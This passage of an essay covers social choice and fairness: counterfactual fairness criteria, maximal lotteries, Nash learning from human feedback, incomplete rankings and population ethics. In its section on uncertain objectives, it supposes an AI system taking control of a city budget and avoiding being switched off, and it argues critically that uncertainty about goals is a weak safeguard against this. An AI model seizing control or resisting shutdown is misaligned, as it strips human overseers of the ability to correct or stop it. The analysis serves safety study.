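One family of fairness criteria replaces recorded outcomes with what would happen if the college admitted an applicant. This corrects a defect in ordinary records, which cannot show how a rejected applicant would have done. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is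 the same in each group.

But they conflict in the same way as the statistical criteria, because Chouldechova's identity applies to hypothetical outcomes as much as to actual ones. If the earlier tool, with error rates of 20% in both groups, chose whom to admit, 20% of rejected applicants in one group and about 6% in the other would have graduated had they been admitted.

The other family concerns how a characteristic such as race affects the decision. Counterfactual fairness requires that applicants with a given record would have the same chance of admission if their race, and everything that race affects, had been different. Path-specific fairness applies this test only to causal paths that someone considers illegitimate.

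Suppose an applicant scored 1100 on an admissions test. If the applicant had belonged to another racial group, better schools would have added 100 points by improving preparation, and paid coaching would have added another 50 without improving preparation. Counterfactual fairness compares the actual applicant with one who scored 1250. A college that objects only to the effect of coaching would compare the applicant with one who scored 1150.

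Both families need information that admissions records do not contain. To estimate how rejected applicants would have done, a researcher might assume that they resemble admitted applicants with the same records. Path-specific fairness requires a diagram of what causes what, a way to separate the effects of each path, and a clear meaning for "changing someone's race". Researchers can sometimes avoid having to define such a change by altering only what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. Such experiments can detect bias in the person reading the application, but not the effects of unequal schooling.

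Even with perfect causal knowledge, these criteria replace the original conflict with a new one. A college that satisfies path-specific fairness can still have unequal error rates. People who disagreed about which error rates matter may now disagree about which causal routes are legitimate, and a causal diagram can clarify that disagreement but not settle it. For example, they may disagree about whether a college should accept differences in preparation that come from unequal schools.

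### Worse on every stated goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues found a further problem with both families. If everyone with a stake in admissions wants more graduates, more diversity or both, then policies that meet the causal criteria are almost always worse, in everyone's view, than some other policy the college could adopt. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible part of all possible populations.

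An extreme example is an admissions lottery, which satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them from an underrepresented group, apply for 100 places. Their average chance of graduating is 50%, but 60 people in each group have a 90% chance. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 50 of the 100 graduate. If the college instead admits 100 of the applicants with a 90% chance, 60 from the underrepresented group and 40 from the other, about 90 graduate and the class is more diverse.

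Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that one prominent causal definition forces the college to give all applicants the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. Counterfactual fairness shows how this can happen. If everyone in one group would have scored exactly 50 points more had they belonged to the other, the college can satisfy the criterion by adding 50 points to their scores. But usually nobody knows exactly what a person would have scored. An applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance over all the records they might have had.

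The highest chance any applicant has is the average of the chances given by the records that applicant might have had. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is equally high, so each of those records must also bring the highest chance. The same argument then applies to people who actually have those records. If these links between records eventually reach everyone, all applicants have the same chance.

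This is strong evidence against using causal criteria to get better outcomes. It has less force against someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of a biased test. That person cares about how the college decides as well as who graduates, so the theorem does not cover their preferences. One can give the same reply to Kaplow and Shavell's argument that fairness can leave everyone worse off. The better policy in the example also uses race to choose whom to admit, which a 2023 Supreme Court ruling largely bars American colleges from doing.

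## Lotteries and taking turns

The admissions lottery ignored everything the college knew about its applicants. A rule can instead use chance only to decide what people's preferences leave open. Voting rules can hardly avoid using chance in this way. If one voter prefers a and another prefers b, a rule that picks a single winner without chance has to favor either a voter or an option. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, notes that common rules such as the Borda count avoid chance only when there is no tie, and that people usually break ties by drawing lots.

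### Drawing one ballot at random

The simplest lottery is random dictatorship. An official draws one ballot, each equally likely to be drawn, and its top option wins. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its top option wins, so no voter gains by lying about their favorite. The rule also never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out random dictatorship because it covers only rules without chance.

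Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only rules with both properties when voters strictly rank at least three options. The first property is that no voter can ever raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. The second is that the rule never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. A random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and picks its top option, but it may be more likely to draw some voters' ballots than others'.

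Such rules never choose a compromise that is nobody's favorite. If five friends have five different favorite restaurants and the same second choice, random dictatorship never sends them to the second choice, although it would beat each favorite by four votes to one. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) proves that with m options, a rule under which voters can't gain by lying can guarantee at most a 2/m chance to an option that beats all others by majority. With ten options, that is 20%. One rule reaches this limit by making each option's chance proportional to the number of majority contests it wins, but it sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another. Even if each such option is allowed a chance of up to 5%, with four options any rule under which voters can't gain by lying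 must still work as a random dictatorship at least 80% of the time.

Even with two options, random dictatorship can satisfy fewer voters on average than majority rule. If two of three voters prefer option a, random dictatorship gives each of them their preferred option with probability 2/3 and the third voter theirs with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. Majority rule always chooses a, which raises the average to 2/3 but leaves the third voter with no chance of getting their preferred option.

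### Computing a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin of x over y is the share of voters who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. Suppose voters hold Condorcet's three rankings in unequal numbers:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |
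| 35% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 60% to 40%, a margin of 0.2. B beats C by 65% to 35%, a margin of 0.3, and C beats A by 75% to 25%, a margin of 0.5. Let a, b and c be the chances of the three options. We want the lottery to break even against each option:

- Against A: 0.5c - 0.2b = 0, so b = 2.5c
- Against B: 0.2a - 0.3c = 0, so a = 1.5c
- Against C: 0.3b - 0.5a = 0, which follows from the other two

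The chances add up to 1, so 5c = 1 and the lottery is A 30%, B 50%, C 20%. This lottery breaks even against each option. Against A, it gains 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from draws of C and loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from draws of B. Against B it gains and loses 0.06, and against C, 0.15. Any other lottery is a mixture of A, B and C, so it also breaks even against this one.

Random dictatorship would give A a 25% chance, B 40% and C 35%. The maximal lottery gives A a higher chance than C, although fewer voters rank A first, because each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the highest chance because it is the only option that beats C, which has the largest winning margin.

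A theorem by John von Neumann about two-player games guarantees that every profile has a maximal lottery. If one option beats all the others, it wins with certainty, so this method uses chance much less often than random dictatorship. But the lottery is unbeaten only before the draw. If A is drawn, 75% of voters would prefer C.

### What a maximal lottery keeps and what it gives up

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, studied two properties:

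- Population-consistency: if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of an option, which every voter ranks next to it, leaves the chances of all other options alone. The variants divide the original option's chance as they would if they were the only options.

They proved that, under mild technical conditions, no rule without chance has both properties, and that choosing maximal lotteries is the only rule with chance that does. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) adapts the proof to finite electorates. The result requires an unlimited number of possible options.

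In the example, suppose a fourth option, D, is a variant of C, and 60% of voters prefer C to D. The lottery stays at 30%, 50% and 20%, with no chance for D. This is an advantage over the Borda count, under which a paraphrase changed the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that the advantage does not extend to near-copies, however close. For example, if x beats y by 50.1% to 49.9% and a slightly better version of y beats both, adding that version reduces x's chance of winning from 100% to zero.

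Maximal lotteries also seem to escape Arrow's theorem. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) consider collective preferences between lotteries and drop the requirement that these be transitive. They show that only one rule then treats all voters alike and satisfies both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal ones. The rule gives up Arrow's social ordering, but because it allows lotteries, there is always an unbeaten option to choose.

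The result also assumes that each voter prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better option, no matter how much better it is. Suppose a patient ranks full recovery first, a limp second and death third. The assumption implies that the patient prefers a treatment with a two-thirds chance of recovery and a one-third chance of death to one that leaves a limp for certain. If people instead compare lotteries by expected utility, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment of voters are compatible only if each voter only sorts the options into two classes, such as good and bad. The assumption about lotteries seems to me the weakest part of the escape, because it ignores how much is at stake.

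Voters can also manipulate maximal lotteries. Suppose three voters rank A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. C beats both other options, so it wins for certain. If the first voter instead submits A, B, C, the ballots form Condorcet's profile and each option gets a one-third chance. If that voter values A at 1, C at 0.1 and B at 0, the false ballot raises their expected utility from 0.1 to about 0.37.

Spoilers also remain possible. When only A and B are running, Condorcet's three voters choose A for certain, but adding C raises B's chance from zero to a third, as *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) observes. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the lottery can also shift sharply after a small change in the population, even if the winner of each pairing stays the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one percentage point, so all three have equal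 chances. If 3.5% of voters switch from preferring A to preferring C, C's margin over A rises to eight points and B's chance jumps from 33% to 80%, though nobody has changed their mind about B. The paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best guarantee across a range of plausible populations.

### Rights and populations

A lottery helps less with Sen's paradox. Every outcome it could pick for Prude and Lewd overrides one person's right or a preference they share. A coin toss could spread the losses evenly, but minimal liberty requires that each person's right be respected every time.

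In population ethics, the question is which population is better, and drawing lots cannot answer it. A government could still draw lots between policies, but it would then need to rank prospects, and by Thornley's theorem the conflict arises there too.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Standard reward training must give every response a number. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, instead trains a network to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It then trains two language models against each other to produce the preferred response, until neither could do better by changing its behavior alone. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also connects the method to maximal lotteries. If raters had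 the preferences in the worked example, the trained model would give response A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%.

Liu and colleagues proved that if no pair of responses is tied and the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model settles on a single response exactly when that response beats every other by majority. Otherwise it mixes at least three. A cycle among some of the responses does not guarantee mixing. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the model always gives the fourth.

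Liu and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. In their model of random raters, a response that beats all others becomes rare as the number of responses grows, though slowly for small panels. With three raters, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance that such a response exists. But mixing occurs only when majority preferences form a cycle, and a large minority can exist without one. If 51% of raters prefer x to everything else, the language model always answers x, while random dictatorship would give the other 49% their favorites 49% of the time.

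*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a later variant that removes the randomness from the first answer. One model answers first, and a second model sees that answer and tries to improve on it. The best first answer is the one that loses least badly to its strongest rival. In the worked example this is B, which gets 40% of the vote against A. If the user asks again, the second model offers A and, on a third request, C. A user who likes C best is therefore sure to see it by the third attempt, compared with a 49% chance from three draws of the maximal lottery. In an experiment with a small language model, a learned model of human preferences favored the second answer over the first about 60% of the time.

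### Should the same question get different answers by chance?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so users already see some variation in wording. A mixed solution can also vary the substance of the answers. This is harmless and often welcome for a poem or a list of gift ideas. Halpern and colleagues suggest that variety over repeated use is particularly valuable in creative work, but Pásztor and colleagues warn that it may be undesirable where people need consistency and reliability. If raters' disagreement about the right dose of a drug produces a cycle, the developer should find out which dose is correct instead of having the model choose at random.

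A lottery is harder to justify for contested political questions, because each user would receive one view and probably not know that others had received a different one. An answer that describes the main views would serve them all better. Nash learning would choose that answer every time if it were among the responses and most raters preferred it to each one-sided answer. I would accept a lottery only if each answer in it were good enough to give to everyone. Majority margins do not guarantee this, because they only compare responses with one another.

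### Randomized risk scores

In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed that random selection can also equalize one kind of error between two groups while keeping a risk score calibrated. Their method ignores the data on some randomly chosen members of the group with the more accurate predictions and gives them the group's base rate as their score.

Suppose a calibrated score gives everyone in group 1 either 0.9 or 0, and everyone in group 2 either 0.8 or 0. Nobody who scores 0 has the outcome, so people with the outcome average 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Now give a random quarter of group 1 a score of 0.5, its base rate:

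| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Average score of people with the outcome | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average score of people without it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The score is still calibrated, because half of the people in a random quarter of group 1 have the outcome. People with the outcome now have the same average score in both groups. But the predictions for group 1 are less accurate, and the gap between the two groups' average scores for people without the outcome has grown from 0.05 to 0.15. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method of meeting both requirements does better if the original scores are the best available. Chance determines which individuals are harmed. A defendant whose record showed no risk may now get a score of 0.5 and be detained, although nobody in group 2 benefits.

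Someone might hope to satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute by alternating between two tools. Take two from earlier, for groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. Both miss 20% of people with the outcome. Tool 1 has equal positive predictive values, and tool 2 has equal false positive rates. A court uses each for half its cases, chosen at random:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
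| False positive rates | 20% and 5% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 12.5% |
| Positive predictive values | 80% and 80% | 80% and 50% | 80% and 62% |

Alternating between the two tools fails both tests, but it misses each by less than the tool that does worse on that test. It could not have passed both, because the two tools used in turn form another classifier, and Chouldechova's identity applies to that classifier too.

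### Sharing decisions over time

A group that makes repeated decisions can take turns instead of relying on luck. The computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced the term "perpetual voting" for rules that give more weight to voters who have often lost in past decisions. One such rule divides the weight of each person's vote by one plus the number of times they have got their way.

Suppose three of five colleagues always want Thai food for lunch and two always want Italian. On the first day Thai wins by 3 to 2. The three winners' votes then count half, so Italian wins the next day by 2 to 1.5. Everyone has now won once, so all votes count half and Thai wins the third day by 1.5 to 1. Over five days the group eats Thai three times and Italian twice, in proportion to the number of people who want each. Majority rule would choose Thai every day. Random dictatorship gives the right proportion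 on average, but has about an 8% chance of choosing Thai on all five days.

Keeping a record of who lost earlier votes gives people a new reason to lie. A colleague who prefers Thai but expects it to win anyway can vote for Italian, appear to lose, and get a stronger vote in the next decision.

Some decisions can be divided among the options at once, without taking turns. Brandl and Brandt (2017) give an example in which the majority preferences of 100 delegates form a cycle over four budget proposals. If the probabilities in the maximal lottery are treated as shares of the money, two proposals get one sixth each and another gets two thirds, which puts 25% of the budget into education and 30% into health. This makes sense only if a mixture of budgets is worth roughly the weighted average of their values, which may not hold for a project like a bridge, because half the money may buy nothing.

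Averaging over time is fair when the same people share the gains and losses, the stakes are similar each time, and every outcome is acceptable by itself. Taking turns choosing lunch meets all three conditions. Criminal sentencing fails the first, because a defendant wrongly jailed in March gains nothing when the court is lenient toward someone else in April. Taking turns overriding Prude's and Lewd's rights fails the third, because each turn wrongs one of them.

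An irreversible choice rules out taking turns. Once a city has demolished a historic district, the residents who wanted to keep it cannot have their way next year. Giving them more weight in later votes might compensate them, but only if those votes offer something they value as much. Drawing lots before the decision would still have given both sides a chance. But Brandl and colleagues note that cautious voters may prefer a sure outcome to a lottery when there is only one decision, because no later draws can make up for an unlucky one.

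## Leaving some options unranked

A more modest approach than drawing lots or taking turns, which both settle every choice, is to leave some pairs of options unranked. Arrow requires the social ordering to be transitive and to compare every pair of options. Many theorists find the second requirement easier to give up. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote the mathematician Robert Aumann, who thought it perhaps the most questionable axiom in utility theory.

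If a rule may leave some pairs unranked, it can meet all of Arrow's other conditions by ranking x at least as high as y exactly when every voter does. The result is transitive because each voter's ranking is, and no voter is a dictator. Holliday and Kelley think such a rule may suit some small committees. But it leaves most pairs unranked, including every pair in Condorcet's profile. If voters rank the options independently and at random, three voters agree about a given pair 25% of the time, and ten voters about 0.2% of the time.

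### Why somebody holds a veto

A rule can rank more pairs than this only if it gives fewer people a veto. An oligarchy is a group that decides the ranking of any two options whenever its members agree, and in which any member who prefers x to y can stop the rule from ranking y above x.

Gibbard proved the first theorem about oligarchies around 1970 but did not publish the proof until 2014, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. He required the rule to compare every pair, but allowed it to tie x with y and y with z while putting x above z. Every such rule that meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, unanimity and IIA has an oligarchy, and the rule ties any pair its members disagree about. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, required full transitivity but allowed the rule to leave pairs unranked. These rules also have an oligarchy,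 and when its members disagree about a pair, the rule leaves that pair unranked.

The proof starts like that of Arrow's theorem, with a decisive group that we try to shrink. In Arrow's proof, whenever we split the group, one part was still decisive, because the rule had to compare every pair. Here the rule can leave pairs unranked, so the shrinking can stop before the group is down to one person. Let G be a decisive group with no smaller decisive group inside it, and suppose that one member, Ida, prefers x to y.

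| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ida | x, w, y |
| The rest of G | x and y in any order, then w |
| Everyone else | w above y, with x anywhere |

Everyone in G prefers x to w, so x ranks above w. If y ranked above x, it would also rank above w. But only the members of G other than Ida prefer y to w, so they would be decisive without her, which contradicts the choice of G. Ida therefore blocks y from ranking above x, and by IIA she can do so in every profile.

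A dictator is an oligarchy of one. If the rule treats all voters alike, everyone belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark describes a tradeoff between these extremes, because the more people share power, the fewer pairs of options the rule can rank. Gibbard objected to both small oligarchies, which he considered undemocratic, and large ones, which he described as "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

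We could ask only that the ranking contain no cycles. Suppose there are m options, no voter is indifferent, and x ranks above y only if more than (m - 1)/m of voters prefer it. Fewer than 1/m of the voters would then oppose each link in a cycle. A cycle has at most m links, so at least one voter would agree with all of them, which is impossible for someone with a consistent ranking. With three options, the rule requires more than two thirds of the votes. With ten, it requires more than 90%, which gives everyone a veto if there are ten voters or fewer. Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that if there are more options than voters, any rule that avoids cycles and meets Arrow's other conditions gives some individual a veto over many pairwise rankings. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that this person can block approaches 100%.

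Holliday and Kelley conclude that a practical rule must weaken IIA too. One example is Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the earlier example, A beat B by 20 points, B beat C by 30 and C beat A by 50. Split Cycle ignores A's win, so B ranks above C, C ranks above A, and neither A nor B ranks above the other. B is the only unbeaten option, and nobody holds a veto.

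Duddy and Piggins weaken the veto in another way, by using degrees of truth. If 999 of 1,000 voters prefer x to y and one objects, the unanimity rule leaves the pair unranked. Duddy and Piggins would instead treat "x is better than y" as true to degree 0.999. This describes near-agreement much better, but it doesn't tell a group what to choose when the degrees form a cycle, as in Condorcet's profile, where each degree is two thirds.

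### What makes two things incomparable?

In ethics, the reason for leaving options unranked is usually that values conflict. Parfit asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was. But they were not equally great either, because a Bach who had also finished *The Art of Fugue* would have been slightly greater than the real one and still not greater than Einstein. Philosophers explain such cases in several ways:

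- Strict incomparability: there is no basis for a comparison, as between one person's height and another's intelligence. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, keeps the word "incomparable" for these cases.
- Parity: the philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two things can be comparable without one being better or the two being equally good. They are then "on a par", which is a fourth relation.
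- Imprecision: Parfit thought that Einstein and Bach were imprecisely equal. We can compare scientists with composers, since Einstein was a greater genius than many bad composers, but only roughly. Nebel treats this as the same thing as parity.
- Vagueness: on a view that Broome has defended, one of the three ordinary relations does hold, but it is indeterminate which, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

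These explanations matter less for the population paradoxes than one might expect. Hedden points out in *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that one can restate a solution based on incomparability in terms of vagueness. Either way, there are several acceptable complete rankings, and x is definitely better than y only if it is higher in all of them, just as the unanimity rule places x above y only if every voter does.

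### A range of critical levels

Critical-band utilitarianism applies this idea to the value of adding people. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, connect it to Broome's remark that we intuitively regard adding a person as neutral over a range of welfare levels, not just at one. The theory uses every critical level in some range. It ranks one population at least as high as another of a different size only if all these levels agree. With a range from 0 to 5, the populations in the Mere Addition Paradox have these values:

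| Population | Critical level 0 | Critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| A-plus: 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | -300,000 |
| Z: 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | -200,000 |

Z is better than A-plus, and A is incomparable with both. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not rank A above Z, as most people who reject that conclusion do. Raising the bottom of the range to 4 would put A above Z, but lives at level 3 would then count against a population, which leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Even with the original range, adding ten people at level -100 is not worse than adding a thousand at level 3, because the ten terrible lives rank higher at the critical level of 5.

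Broome objects that the theory has no good explanation of why these populations are incomparable. Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying with his mother. Plausibly, neither choice was better, because patriotism and love are different values, but an extra happy person only adds more of a value that the population already has. Nebel accepts this objection and looks instead for a conflict of values within each life, between dimensions of wellbeing that no single scale can measure. The resulting theory is related to Lexical Totalism, so its defenders have to answer Thornley's argument about risk.

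### Small losses of quality

Parfit (2016) also relied on a conflict between values. Suppose ten billion people are at welfare level 100, and each later population is ten times as large with 95% of the welfare per person. Each step looks like an improvement, but after 69 steps everyone is below level 3. Parfit replied that no step is an improvement. The larger population has more welfare, but the best things in people's lives, such as art, science and deep love, are slightly worse, so the two populations are only imprecisely equal.

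Imprecise equality is not transitive. Being a writer might be imprecisely as good for you as being a doctor, and being a doctor imprecisely as good as being a slightly less successful writer, even though the first writing career is clearly better than the second. Similarly, the first population in a sequence can be better than the last even if each is imprecisely as good as the next.

Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, objects that a life barely worth living can contain the best things. It might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Moving toward such lives doesn't require anyone to lose art or love, so Parfit's explanation fails and the Repugnant Conclusion returns for this kind of life. It then returns for drab lives too, because by Egalitarian Dominance, a population of the same size in which everyone has a drab but slightly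 better life is better still.

Arrhenius also considers a chain that adds people and then evens out their welfare. In one step, the best-off fall from 101 to 99 while everyone else rises from 95 to 99. Parfit admitted it was implausible to call the result only imprecisely equal, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that the best things in life may improve for everyone who gains, so there is no clear conflict of values. Even if there were, gains to enough people should outweigh a slight loss to one person. This is a strong objection, because Non-Elitism requires only that.

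### Almost better

If none of Parfit's steps is an improvement, why do they all look like improvements? Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, answer that incomparability comes in degrees. They call x "almost better" than y if nearly all permissible rankings put x higher. Suppose each permissible ranking has one point in the chain where quality drops too far for numbers to make up for it, but the rankings disagree about where. With four populations, there are three possibilities:

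| Where quality drops too far | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Between P1 and P2 | P1, P4, P3, P2 |
| Between P2 and P3 | P2, P1, P4, P3 |
| Between P3 and P4 | P3, P2, P1, P4 |

Each population beats the one before it in two of the three rankings, yet P1 beats P4 in all three. With a hundred populations, each could beat the one before it in about 99% of the rankings, which people could easily mistake for unanimity.

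Hedden notes that "almost better" works like majority voting among rankings, which is why it can form a cycle. He doubts that the permissible rankings look like those in the table. He finds it more natural that the populations get better up to some peak and then get steadily worse, with the peak's position left vague. The rankings would then be single-peaked, and majority voting among single-peaked rankings does not produce cycles.

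Hedden also asks why a ranking should have only one sharp drop. If we can divide lives into great and good, we can also divide them into great, very good and good. The four populations have three gaps between them, and there are seven ways to place drops in one or more of those gaps. Each gap contains a drop in four of the seven resulting rankings, so each step is now a change for the worse on a majority of them. Hedden's objections show how much the proposal depends on a particular choice of permissible rankings, but they do not refute it.

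Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that the proposal has another drawback. To block the chain that evens out people's welfare, it would have to give inequality a great deal of weight. One population might then fail to be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it was better off.

### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

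Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions, such as how to allocate scarce medical care, should not have objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. When a person cannot say which of two outcomes is better, designers usually assume that the person lacks information or is indifferent. Eckersley adds that the person may be torn between aims that cannot be traded off.

One way to represent this is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that in a cyclic theorem we must then leave at least two conditions undecided. If a ranking followed all the conditions but one, transitivity would settle the last comparison in a way that violates the remaining condition. Hájek and Rabinowicz credit Toby Handfield with a similar result about chains of populations. The point also applies to Sen's paradox. If we respect both Prude's right and Lewd's, transitivity puts "Lewd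 reads it" above "Prude reads it", against their unanimous preference. To leave that pair unranked, we must also leave at least one of the rights undecided.

Arrhenius's conditions require some populations to be at least as good as others, so a theory that leaves those populations unranked relative to each other fails to satisfy the conditions. His sixth theorem therefore holds for incomplete rankings too. Leaving pairs unranked only lets a theory decline to endorse a condition without endorsing its opposite.

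Eckersley's other proposal is to give the system a probability distribution over complete orderings. Every ordering violates at least one of the n conditions, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With five conditions, some condition has at least a 20% chance of being violated. No better general bound is possible, because there could be n orderings, each with probability 1/n, that each violate only one condition, a different one in each case. With three conditions, the three rankings in Condorcet's profile can serve as these orderings.

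The bound is less demanding if we count individual comparisons. The chain that illustrated Arrhenius's sixth theorem used General Non-Extreme Priority 2,000 times. A system could be more than 99.9% confident in each comparison in that chain, although at least one must be wrong, as with the predictions in Moberger's lottery.

Whether the original theorem applies also depends on how the system uses its probabilities. If it gives every outcome a numerical value under each ordering and then maximizes the average, it has a complete ranking again, and the theorem applies. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the second-best by some margin, and otherwise asking a person.

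### Are uncertain objectives safer?

Eckersley conjectures about safety that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, because other people are likely to interfere with any very specific goal. A second conjecture is that agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. The support for both is an analogy with human politics, in which totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty.

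The analogy is suggestive, but a system can be uncertain about ends and still be certain about means. Suppose it doesn't know whether a city should spend its money on hospitals, schools or parks. Each goal may be easier to achieve if the system controls the budget and nobody can switch it off. All its orderings would then favor taking control, so even the unanimity rule would recommend it. The exception in the second conjecture would also apply, since people who can switch the system off threaten all three goals.

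Uncertainty by itself seems a weak safeguard. The system would have a reason to leave people in charge if some of its orderings valued people's freedom to decide, but that reason comes from what the orderings contain rather than from uncertainty. It would also have a reason if it needed people's answers to learn which goal was right, but only while it still had something to learn.

### Acting on an incomplete ranking

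An incomplete ranking can still guide action. Weymark notes that if the ranking is transitive, any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. With critical levels from 0 to 5, for example, Z is better than A-plus, so we can rule out A-plus and choose either A or Z.

Eckersley lists several other responses, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but none always works. A hospital system that does nothing when two patients need the last intensive-care bed leaves both without it. Asking a person takes time, and the person may be unable to rank the options for the same reason the system was.

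Choosing any unbeaten option can also go wrong when choices come one after another. Suppose you give up the successful writing career in Parfit's example to become a doctor, and later give up medicine for the less successful writing career. Neither choice was a mistake on its own, since the two options were incomparable each time. But you end up with a worse writing career than the one you first gave up.

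The idea of "almost better" makes such sequences more tempting. Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that if nearly all permissible rankings favor an option, it seems we ought to choose it. Someone who follows this advice moves from P1 to P2, P3 and finally P4, which every permissible ranking puts below P1. This brings back the Repugnant Conclusion as a claim about what to choose.

One remedy is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already passed over. This blocks the second career change and the move to P4. It also makes the right choice depend on history, because a doctor who was never offered the better writing career would be free to take the lesser one. Following the policy requires remembering which options were passed over, so an AI system that starts each conversation afresh, or several systems that make decisions in turn, would need shared records.

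### Risk scores

Leaving options unranked does not help with the fairness theorems, because they contain no ranking to leave incomplete. A court might decline to score defendants whose cases are hard to predict, but Chouldechova's identity would still apply to everyone it did score. The court might also decide that two tools are incomparable because each is fairer by a different measure, but it would still have to use one or neither, and the conflict would remain in any tool it used.

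## When the conflicting demands belong to an AI objective

A court can decline to use a risk score, but an AI assistant in use has to do something with every request. Its designer therefore has to settle conflicts that a philosopher could leave open. Whether an impossibility theorem stands in the way depends on what the designer wants:

- Arrow's theorem applies to a rule that ranks options using only other rankings and has to work for whatever rankings it receives.
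- Sen's applies to an assistant that lets two or more people decide their own private matters, and never chooses an outcome when everyone prefers another, whatever people's preferences are.
- Arrhenius's theorems apply to an objective that compares futures in which different numbers of people exist.
- The fairness theorems apply to a filter that predicts which users will misuse a tool, if misuse is more common in one group than in another.

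A designer who only wants correct answers to arithmetic questions faces none of these conflicts. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which describes an AI system as a function from people's preferences to behavior, also says that how much each condition matters depends on the application. Treating everyone's preferences alike, for example, suits a public chatbot better than a hospital system that both surgeons and visitors use.

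Arrow's theorem can arise in two ways, because the rankings may come from people who disagree or from the designer's own criteria.

### People who disagree

Before combining people's views, a designer must decide whose views to include. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers cannot leave it to the AI. A system that asks people who should have a say must first choose whom to ask, just as men had to vote to give women the vote. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whichever Twitter users talked to it, and they soon taught it obscenities. Future generations cannot answer a survey, although decisions about energy and pollution may affect them more than anyone alive. Arrow's conditions do not protect people whom the designer leaves out of the profile.

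Once the designer has chosen the people, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare policies by their effect on each person, measured against choosing between two options by coin flip. Suppose an assistant makes two kinds of decision for Ana and Ben, equally often. In the first, option 1 is worth 4 more than option 2 to Ana and 2 less to Ben. In the second, option 1 is worth 2 more to Ana and 4 less to Ben.

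| Policy | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 (Ana's favorite) | 1.5 | -1.5 |
| Always option 2 (Ben's favorite) | -1.5 | 1.5 |
| Option 1 in the first kind, option 2 in the second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow Ana or Ben, chosen by lot | 0 | 0 |

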